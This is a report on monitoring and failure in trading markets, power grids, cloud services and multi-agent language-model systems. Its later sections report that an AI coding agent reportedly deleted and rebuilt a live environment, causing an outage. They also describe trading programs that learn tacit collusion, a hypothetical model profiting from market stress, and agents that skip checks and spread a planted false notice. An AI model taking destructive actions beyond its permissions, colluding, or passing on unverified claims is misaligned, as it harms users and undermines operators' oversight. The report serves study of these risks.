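| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders start selling what they had bought, and the price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
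| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers. |

The pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which stops trading when pending orders would move the price too far at once. Five seconds was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but it gave buyers time to return. Intervention can therefore work even when nobody knows the cause, provided someone has decided in advance what should trigger it.

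The fall had already reached the share market through arbitrage, in which traders buy in one market and sell in another to profit from price differences. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved sharply, so staff could check the data for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders then matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares in large companies sold for a cent each. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

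The rules at the time did not stop the fall. A market-wide halt required a 10% drop in the Dow, which fell about 9%. The mutual fund company's order was legal. Traders could see prices and volumes, but not who was selling or how much that seller had left to sell.

Regulators learned much of this slowly. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared 12 days after the crash. *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, an article in the trade publication FOW, reported that about 250 firms had traded E-Mini futures between 2 and 3 p.m., and that regulators had noticed one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. The regulators' final report appeared on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, which had lasted minutes.

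### Disputes over the cause

CME rejected the emphasis on one order. It said that the order made up less than 9% of E-Mini volume while the program was running, and that more than half of the selling took place as prices recovered. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the joint report as showing that there was "no one culprit".

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-Mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before. Kirilenko worked at the CFTC at the time, so the study was not fully independent of the official inquiry. In a 2014 version, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants, which moved prices against them. In the version accepted for publication in 2017, they emphasise that these firms did not change their trading pattern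 when prices fell. If so, a monitor that compared each firm with its own normal behaviour would probably have raised no alarm, because the danger came from the combination of ordinary behaviour and an unusually large order.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders with the intent to cancel them. According to the CFTC, his orders on 6 May at times made up 20% to 29% of all visible E-Mini sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

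CME had noticed some of his activity. On the day of the crash, it told him in a message that traders must enter orders in good faith. The official report did not mention spoofing. Spoofing is hard to detect in a record of completed trades, because an order cancelled in time never becomes a trade.

Sarao's conviction did not establish that he caused the crash. He had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied order messages as well as trades. They judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash and blamed market conditions combined with the large sell order, much as the official report had. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage between E-Mini futures and a fund tracking the same index. They found that it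 happened about a minute before the crash and cut the large seller off from buyers elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the crash. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed a measure of one-sided trading, called VPIN, and reported that it was unusually high before prices collapsed. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated it and found that it peaked after the crash. The dispute is partly about how to classify trades as purchases or sales, so even with a detailed record, researchers did not settle whether a warning had been available.

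### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012, Knight updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, or software setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, the firm moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

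A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. From 212 parent orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

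The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, orders for the early session caused an internal system to send 97 e-mails to a group of staff. The messages named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The SEC does not say how many other automated messages the same people received, so the e-mails may have stood out less at the time than they do in hindsight.

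When the market opened, senior Knight employees saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to customer orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool did not display limits, send automatic alerts or block orders. It also fell behind during heavy trading, which made its reports inaccurate. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where they came from. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

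Detection delay was therefore short, if detection means someone seeing that something is wrong. Interpreting the problem and attributing it to a cause took much longer. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

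More connections inside Knight might have helped restrain its order router, which was tightly connected to the market. Another part of the order system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. The monitoring tool was also not linked to any control that could stop orders.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

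### The rule that already applied to Knight

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls that prevent mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. By August 2012, the main requirements had applied to Knight for more than a year.

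Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and Knight did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out important trading systems, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or just confirm that it existed. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but believed that the certificate confirmed actual compliance.

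Knight had had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not investigate whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The case shows that a rule alone does not ensure effective monitoring. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, so the case is not evidence that monitoring fails when firms comply. The SEC thought that a second check of the servers, or a procedure for acting on the e-mails, could have prevented the losses. Knight owned all the code involved, so it could have made these changes without a supplier's cooperation. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty 14 months after the failure and called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

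### Trading halts for single shares

US exchanges began introducing automatic trading halts for individual companies' shares in June 2010. The early version stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved by 10% within five minutes, but one mistaken trade could trigger a halt. From 2013, a system called Limit Up–Limit Down gradually replaced it. The new system prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies. If buyers and sellers do not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

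The bands block trades at absurd prices, such as the one-cent trades of 2010. Their weakness became clear on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. In a later study, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Professional traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by comparing the two. When halts or late openings hid the prices of many shares in a basket, the comparison became unreliable, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Each halt followed its rule correctly but removed information that traders needed to price other securities. Exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the open and how they restart trading after a halt.

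Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders who expect a trading halt may hurry to sell before it, which makes prices less stable. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, reached a similar result for market-wide halts. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016 and suspended them after they were triggered on two of the first four trading days. This is consistent with the models, but shares were already falling, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the selling the halts caused.

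The right length for a pause is also uncertain. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that in 2011 a joint advisory committee to the two US regulators concluded that CME's five-second pause had worked well in the Flash Crash but could be too short after major news. A short pause suits a temporary shortage of buyers, but it would not have given Knight time to find the missed server.

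### The consolidated audit trail

In 2010, investigators had to assemble records from many exchanges and brokers, which used different formats and did not always identify the customer. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks each order from creation to execution or cancellation. The first contractor fell behind and lost the work, and most brokers did not begin reporting until 2020. Firms objected to the cost and to the collection of customers' personal details. In 2025, the SEC dropped the requirement to report some of those details, and a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the database.

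The audit trail helps regulators record trades and identify who made them more than it helps them intervene in time. Brokers have until the morning after a trade to report it, and by then a failure like Knight's would have been over for most of a day. The audit trail includes cancelled orders, so it can help investigators find spoofing in shares and options. But it does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded the large E-Mini order of 2010 or Sarao's spoofing.

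### AI in trading

Financial authorities have found clear signs that AI use is growing, but much less evidence that it makes traders behave alike. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% every year since 2020, though patents indicate what firms are developing rather than what they use. The IMF also found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds, still a small part of the market, replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year.

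The main fear is that many firms will rely on similar models or data and so buy and sell together. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, described two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, which would be a common-cause failure. Their simultaneous sales could then push prices down and force others to sell. In the second, an autonomous trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely.

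Not all early experiments support the fear that AI traders will herd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a classic laboratory task in which each trader has private information and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own information more than human participants had, and so followed the crowd less, though they followed it more when instructed to maximise profit. The task was far simpler than a market, and ignoring the crowd offers little protection if the models misread the same news in the same way.

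*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes simulations in which trading programs learned by trial and error to coordinate without exchanging messages. The programs traded less aggressively against one another and earned higher profits. If this happened in a real market, investigators looking for an agreement between the firms would find none.

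Regulators do not yet have the data to tell how closely real markets resemble either experiment. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 and other financial centres, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption. Definitions differed between countries, and authorities had little comparable information on which firms relied on which AI suppliers. Trading records can show that many firms sold at the same moment, but without information about their suppliers, an investigator could not easily tell whether the firms shared a model or reacted separately to the same news.

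## Investigations of power-grid and cloud failures

A power company or cloud provider usually has to find a fault while the system keeps running, whereas a stock exchange can stop trading for five minutes while people look for one. Investigators or operators have published detailed accounts of four power-grid and cloud failures: the North American blackout of 2003, the Iberian blackout of April 2025, and outages at Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare in autumn 2025. Only the Cloudflare outage involved a machine-learning model, and the fault was in a data file the model used.

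### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout began in Ohio, where two organisations responsible for monitoring the grid both lost important monitoring tools that afternoon. FirstEnergy, a power company, ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored a wider region.

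MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from part of a grid with a mathematical model to estimate voltages and power flows across all of it. A second program used these estimates to test whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line or power plant. At 12:15 the estimator's error exceeded the acceptable limit because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch.

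Staff noticed the problem at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed in a neighbouring area, and MISO's model did not receive that line's status automatically. A MISO operator mistakenly said the line was working, and nobody phoned the neighbouring grid coordinator to check until about 15:29. The Task Force found that losing this line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. The loss contributed to the blackout only because, without a data link to report it, it kept MISO's estimator from working.

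FirstEnergy's own alarm software had failed in the meantime.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down. | Staff do not test whether the grid could survive another loss. |
| 14:14 | Voltages have begun to fall. | The alarm software stops working, and nobody notices. |
| 14:32 | A major line has failed and reconnected five minutes earlier. | A neighbouring company phones about it, but FirstEnergy has no alarm or record of it. |
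| 14:41 to 14:54 | | The main server fails, then its backup. Automatic pages reach the computer support staff, but the operators remain unaware. |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines fails. | Operators do not know. |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The other two fail. | Outside callers report problems that the operators' screens do not show. |
| 16:06 | Another major line fails, and the cascade begins. | MISO's tools have been fully working again for two minutes. |

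The three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 were all carrying less than their rated load when they sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Monitoring the loads therefore would not have shown that the lines were about to fail.

When the alarm system failed, the screens stopped showing new alarms, just as they would if there were no new problems. FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting valid measurements, so operators could have checked the readings by hand, though slowly, if they had known the alarms had failed. Instead, they used outdated information to dismiss warnings that other people phoned in. General Electric, which had supplied the software, later found that two processes could write to the same data at once, which left the alarm program stuck in a loop. The Task Force pointed out that an alarm system can also report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's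 lacked this function. A common method is to have a program send a regular signal and a separate system alert someone when the signal stops.

As with Knight Capital, monitoring failed at a company that had not followed the rules. FirstEnergy had violated several industry reliability standards, but these were voluntary and carried no fines. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided for binding standards, and the first 83 became enforceable in June 2007.

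### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Operators finished restoring the grid at 0:22 the next morning in Portugal and at 4:00 in Spain, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) convened a panel of 49 experts, led by two experts from grid operators unaffected by the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarises the panel's final report, calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years. It was also the first in Europe to spread through excessive voltage.

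Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the electricity on a grid that nobody consumes but that keeps the voltage stable. Too much of it raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb some of it. Power stations have protective equipment that disconnects them when the voltage gets too high. In Spain, each station that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more stations disconnected.

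ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives most of the sequence.

| Time | On the grid | State of monitoring and control |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:30 | Voltage in Spain varies significantly. | Readings approach the Spanish limit but do not exceed it. |
| From 12:03 | Voltage and power oscillate in two episodes. | Operators detect the oscillations and damp them, and their measures raise the voltage. |
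| 12:32 | Voltage climbs quickly, and small losses of generation begin. | Staff have connected 58% of the shunt reactor capacity, with no time to connect the rest. |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada. | Protective equipment acts faster than people can. |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnect across several provinces. | As above. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe. | Automatic defences disconnect customers but cannot stop the collapse. |
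| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect. | The defences have failed. |

The last of the system shut down at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the loss in Granada, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Grid engineers had designed the automatic defences for shortages of generation, so the defences cut off customers. This was the wrong response to excessive voltage because it reduces the load on power lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

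Spain's means of controlling voltage were already weak. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they cut their output quickly, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage jumped. Conventional power stations had to follow a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time. Some did not meet this requirement, and the rule set no response time or financial penalty. Staff had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and could reconnect them only by hand.

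### Whether the Spanish grid was within its limits

Whether voltages were acceptable before the collapse depends on which limit is used. On the main 400-kilovolt grid, the upper limit was 420 kilovolts in Portugal but 435 in Spain, where the regulator confirmed that voltages up to 435 could occasionally occur. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, published by Modern Power Systems, reports that the morning's readings stayed below 435 kilovolts. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that voltage and frequency were within acceptable limits before 12:03. ENTSO-E judged that the later voltage rise, after operators had damped the oscillations, was also within the operational range.

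EPRI, an American research institute, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that voltages at several places rose above the normal range and into the emergency range during the morning. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which sponsored its study, have an interest in the answer, as does Red Eléctrica. But both accounts can be right about the measurements, because a reading of 430 kilovolts is within the Spanish limit and above the general European limit of 420. Endesa argues that by setting the normal threshold at 435, Red Eléctrica left a margin of only 5 kilovolts, instead of 20, before power stations could disconnect at 440. Bayern Innovativ notes that some stations could disconnect at 435, which left them no margin.

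Even during the collapse, high voltage did not last long enough to count as a formal violation. European rules for classifying grid incidents count high voltage only if it lasts for more than 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, shows that voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds. The earlier oscillations met none of the criteria either. These rules are for reporting incidents rather than running a grid, so the 30-second threshold did not delay anyone's response, but it shows that a threshold suited to slow problems can miss a fast one.

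The Spanish grid came close to collapse while its main readings were within the national limit. This is the strongest evidence in these four cases that a formal boundary can hide danger. The evidence is imperfect because many generators' protection settings did not match the requirements and some conventional power stations had missed their targets. The panel did not assign legal responsibility for these problems.

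Operators also could not see small solar installations, such as those on roofs, and many of these disconnected because of high voltage. The final report found that such disconnections can happen even when voltage on the main grid is acceptable, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Because fault recordings were missing, the panel could not establish why some larger generators had disconnected, according to the passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026). The same lack of information that makes a system hard to monitor can therefore make its failures hard to investigate.

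The links to other countries did not cause this blackout. Damian Cortinas, who chaired ENTSO-E's board, said that doubling their capacity would not have prevented it or sped up the recovery, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. When the lines to France disconnected, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from a small area near the border. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that earlier control of the voltage could have kept the grid from reaching the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025). Operators had about two hours to do this between the first large variations and the collapse, but only seconds once large generators began to disconnect.

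### Amazon Web Services, 19 and 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other firms. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region made DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, unreachable. Many other AWS services need DynamoDB, so they failed too, along with outside products such as the messaging app Signal. Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

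Software reaches DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* explains how two copies of the same program, both working as designed, emptied the address record. One program regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, called the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. AWS runs three so that the work continues if one fails. On 19 October, they interfered with each other in five steps:

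1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its plan to DynamoDB's main address, overwriting the newer one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted old plans, including the one that the first had just applied, which removed every machine from the address record.
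5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked further automatic updates, so people had to repair it by hand.

Engineers restored the record after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours or so.

| Time (Pacific) | What happened | State of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address record becomes empty. | Engineers start investigating immediately. |
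| 12:38 a.m. | The database is still unreachable. | Engineers identify the address record as the cause. |
| 1:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services. | Engineers regain internal tools that they need for the repair. |
| 2:25 | Engineers restore the record. | They can see that new servers still fail to start, but have no procedure for fixing this. |
| 4:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of the server-management system. | Their understanding is good enough for a repair. |
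| 5:30 | Some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, start to fail. | Automatic health checks give wrong results. |
| 6:52 | The load balancers are still failing. | Monitoring detects the problem after 82 minutes. |
| 9:36 | Engineers turn off the automatic response to failed health checks, and connections recover. | They can no longer rely on the health checks. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends. | |

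Some effects of the database outage persisted after the address record was repaired. An AWS program keeps a temporary lease on every physical server it manages and needs DynamoDB to renew the leases every few minutes. During the outage, servers already running customers' software kept running, but their leases expired one after another. When the database came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The program could not recover until engineers limited its incoming work and cleared the queues.

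Another backlog then delayed the network settings that the new servers needed. The health checks tested some servers before their settings had arrived and marked working equipment as faulty. The same equipment passed a few moments later, so the system repeatedly removed it and put it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took more working capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring thus became one of the causes of the outage. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed checks.

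During the outage, invalid data from an internal account system also locked legitimate users out of the website where customers report problems to AWS. AWS had designed the site to bypass the account system if it failed to respond, but this safeguard did not cover cases where the system responded with invalid data.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

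Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused the query that builds a model's feature file to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software allowed at most 200 to control memory use. The duplicates pushed the file over this limit, which crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's software, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

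| Time (UTC) | What happened | State of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Staff change the database's permissions. | Nothing looks wrong. |
| 11:28 | Visitors start seeing errors. | An automated test detects them at 11:31. |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | The errors come and go, then become constant. | Staff investigate a storage service that is also failing, and suspect an attack. |
| 13:05 | Two services bypass the failing software, which reduces the impact. | The cause is not yet certain. |
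| 13:37 | Staff work on restoring an old file. | They are confident that the file triggered the failure. |
| 14:24 | Staff stop sending out new files. | The cause is clear. |
| 14:30 | Most traffic returns to normal. | |
| 17:06 | All services are working. | |

Staff had understandable reasons to suspect an attack. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because only part of the database had received the change at first, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part produced it. Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of very large attacks. Its public status page coincidentally went down too, although it ran on another company's equipment and had no connection to Cloudflare's network, and some staff took this as a sign that someone was attacking both.

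ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the monitoring company, watching from outside, saw errors that pointed to failing servers rather than broken network connections. Only Cloudflare could trace those errors to a file. Cloudflare's own diagnostic tools meanwhile made the problem slightly worse, because they attached debugging information to every error and used so much processing power that websites slowed down.

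The older version of the software did not crash, but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who did not use it saw no effect. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the failures people fear from connected AI, because a model kept producing wrong output and other software acted on it. Cloudflare's timeline describes the crashes, which were easier to see, but Cloudflare does not say how long the wrong scores went unnoticed or how many people they turned away.

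Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers and add more ways to turn off a feature across the whole network. Fast distribution helps Cloudflare respond to attackers, but it also spread the bad file everywhere within minutes. Releasing files to a few machines first would have slowed the bad file's spread, but it would also have slowed Cloudflare's response to attackers.

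### Missing, misleading and late information

FirstEnergy's operators lacked working alarms, though they still had the data they needed. At Cloudflare, a test detected the failure within three minutes, but staff then spent about two hours working out the cause. They stopped the bad files 176 minutes after the first errors. Instant detection would have shortened that time by less than 2%, while finding the cause faster could have shortened it far more.

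In the AWS outage, accurate monitoring helped engineers identify the cause of the database failure in 50 minutes, but health checks later marked working equipment as faulty. An instant diagnosis would have shortened the outage by more than 50 minutes, because fewer leases would have expired before the repair. In Spain, operators could measure the voltage, but the limit they compared it with gave too little warning. Once the large disconnections began, no person could have reacted in time, even with perfect information.

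MISO had no automatic link to alert it to a failed line in the next area, and this missing connection made monitoring harder, as one had at Knight Capital. At AWS, by contrast, the server manager depended on a database it could not reach. A fallback that worked without the database could have contained the damage. A monitor can often receive data about a component's condition without making anything else depend on that component.

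The opacity in these failures came from missing measurements, alerts that reached the wrong staff, and unforeseen interactions between programs. As in the trading failures, it did not come from an uninterpretable model. Better records and tests can reduce this kind of opacity, and AWS and Cloudflare were able to explain their failures in detail soon afterwards. AI models could add to the difficulty, but these cases cannot show by how much.

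### What these investigations cannot show

Investigators write about failures that grew large. AWS, for example, promises a public report only when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers. It does not promise one when a health check removes a broken server and users notice nothing. Suppose that ten published outages began with small faults. The faults that grew into outages could be 1% of 1,000 small faults or 0.01% of 100,000, and the ten reports would look the same. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports how dangerous it is to connect systems, or whether the danger is growing.

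The reports describe some faults that stopped by themselves or that people contained. The FirstEnergy line that failed at 14:27 on the day of the 2003 blackout reconnected successfully, and Spanish operators damped two episodes of oscillation. The reports include these events only because a blackout followed the same day. Grid operators aim to run their systems so that the loss of any single line or generator causes no further failures. Their records of such losses, including the uneventful ones, would be a better basis for estimating how often containment works.

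The sources also differ in how independent they are. Governments investigated the 2003 blackout, and the European panel included experts from both affected and unaffected grid operators. AWS and Cloudflare investigated themselves, and outsiders cannot check their internal logs. Both companies admitted embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more credible, but they still chose what to include. All four accounts benefit from hindsight. Investigators know which phone call or reading mattered, while the people on duty had to pick it out from everything else that was happening, which is harder when there are too many alarms.

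### AI agents as a cause of cloud outages

The automation at AWS and Cloudflare followed fixed rules. An AI agent operating a cloud service can instead choose its own actions, and at least one disputed case suggests what might go wrong. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, saying that an engineer had broader access permissions than intended and that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region.

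Both explanations could be true, since the agent could have chosen a destructive action that the permissions should have prevented. But one calls for better judgement by the agent and the other for tighter access. Amazon has not published as detailed a timeline for this interruption as it did for the October 2025 outage, so outsiders cannot tell what the agent's logs contained or how quickly anyone recognised its role.

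Boris Tane, who founded a company to build AI agents for incident response, has proposed that agents respond first to every alert, fix what they can and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to succeed in many cases and then fail badly in one. In his scenario, the agents do not recognise that a problem is beyond them, and their repairs make it worse. By the time a person joins in, the original fault is hard to separate from the effects of the agents' repairs, and the agents may still be making changes while the person investigates.

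Hochstein is making a forecast, not describing a past outage. Part of it has already happened with simpler automation, when AWS engineers had to turn off an automatic response that was removing working equipment. They knew the rule it followed, so they could predict the effect of disabling it. But an engineer who interrupts an agent halfway through a repair may first have to find out what it has changed and which of those changes to keep.

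## Experiments with connected language-model agents

Researchers can run the same group of AI agents many times and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a real event such as a blackout. They give the agents different roles, such as planner or reviewer, and decide which agents receive one another's messages. They then set a task with a known correct answer and keep a complete record of messages and actions, called a trace.

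Some researchers plant a fault in one agent's instructions or input, so they know where it started. Others let the agents make their own mistakes, which are more realistic but have no known origin. Researchers can use the traces to measure how many agents used the faulty information and how often the final answer was wrong, and to test whether anyone can find the source of a failure.

### Failures that nobody planted

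Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues collected natural failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Experts labelled 150 traces, according to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), and a language model labelled many more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the dataset at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. Cemri and colleagues distinguished 14 types of failure in three classes:

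- System design. An agent ignores part of its task, repeats a finished step or does not recognise when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents. An agent drifts away from the task, fails to ask for missing information, or acts against its own stated reasoning.
- Verification. The group stops too early, skips a check or carries it out wrongly.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, the last agents in a pipeline settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier agents had supplied any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's answers until the group dropped a correct minority view.

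According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all such failures, because a group of capable agents can still be badly structured. The failures are also easy to miss. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. Language models given the same failed answers, along with the correct ones, sometimes disagreed about the cause of the failure.

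### One false statement in chains, stars and meshes

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false statement through small groups of agents built with six popular frameworks. The researchers put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted another agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected the notice.

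| Shape | Who receives messages | Frameworks | How the notice spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The next agent in line | LangChain, MetaGPT | One agent at a time |
| Star | A coordinator and its workers | LangGraph, CrewAI | A sharp jump once the coordinator adopted it |
| Mesh | Every other agent | AutoGen, CAMEL | To nearly all agents within three steps |

In five of the six frameworks, the notice eventually reached every agent. Some of these frameworks included a reviewer or quality tester, so giving an agent the job of checking did not reliably stop the spread. But the notice came from an agent's own instructions, and the others may have had little reason to doubt it or no way to test it.

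Xie and colleagues fitted a model of contagion to these results. In each round, an infected agent has a probability β of infecting each agent that receives its message and a probability δ of recovering. For the mesh, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An uninfected agent that receives messages from three infected agents therefore has a 75% chance of adopting the error in that round (1 − 0.63³).

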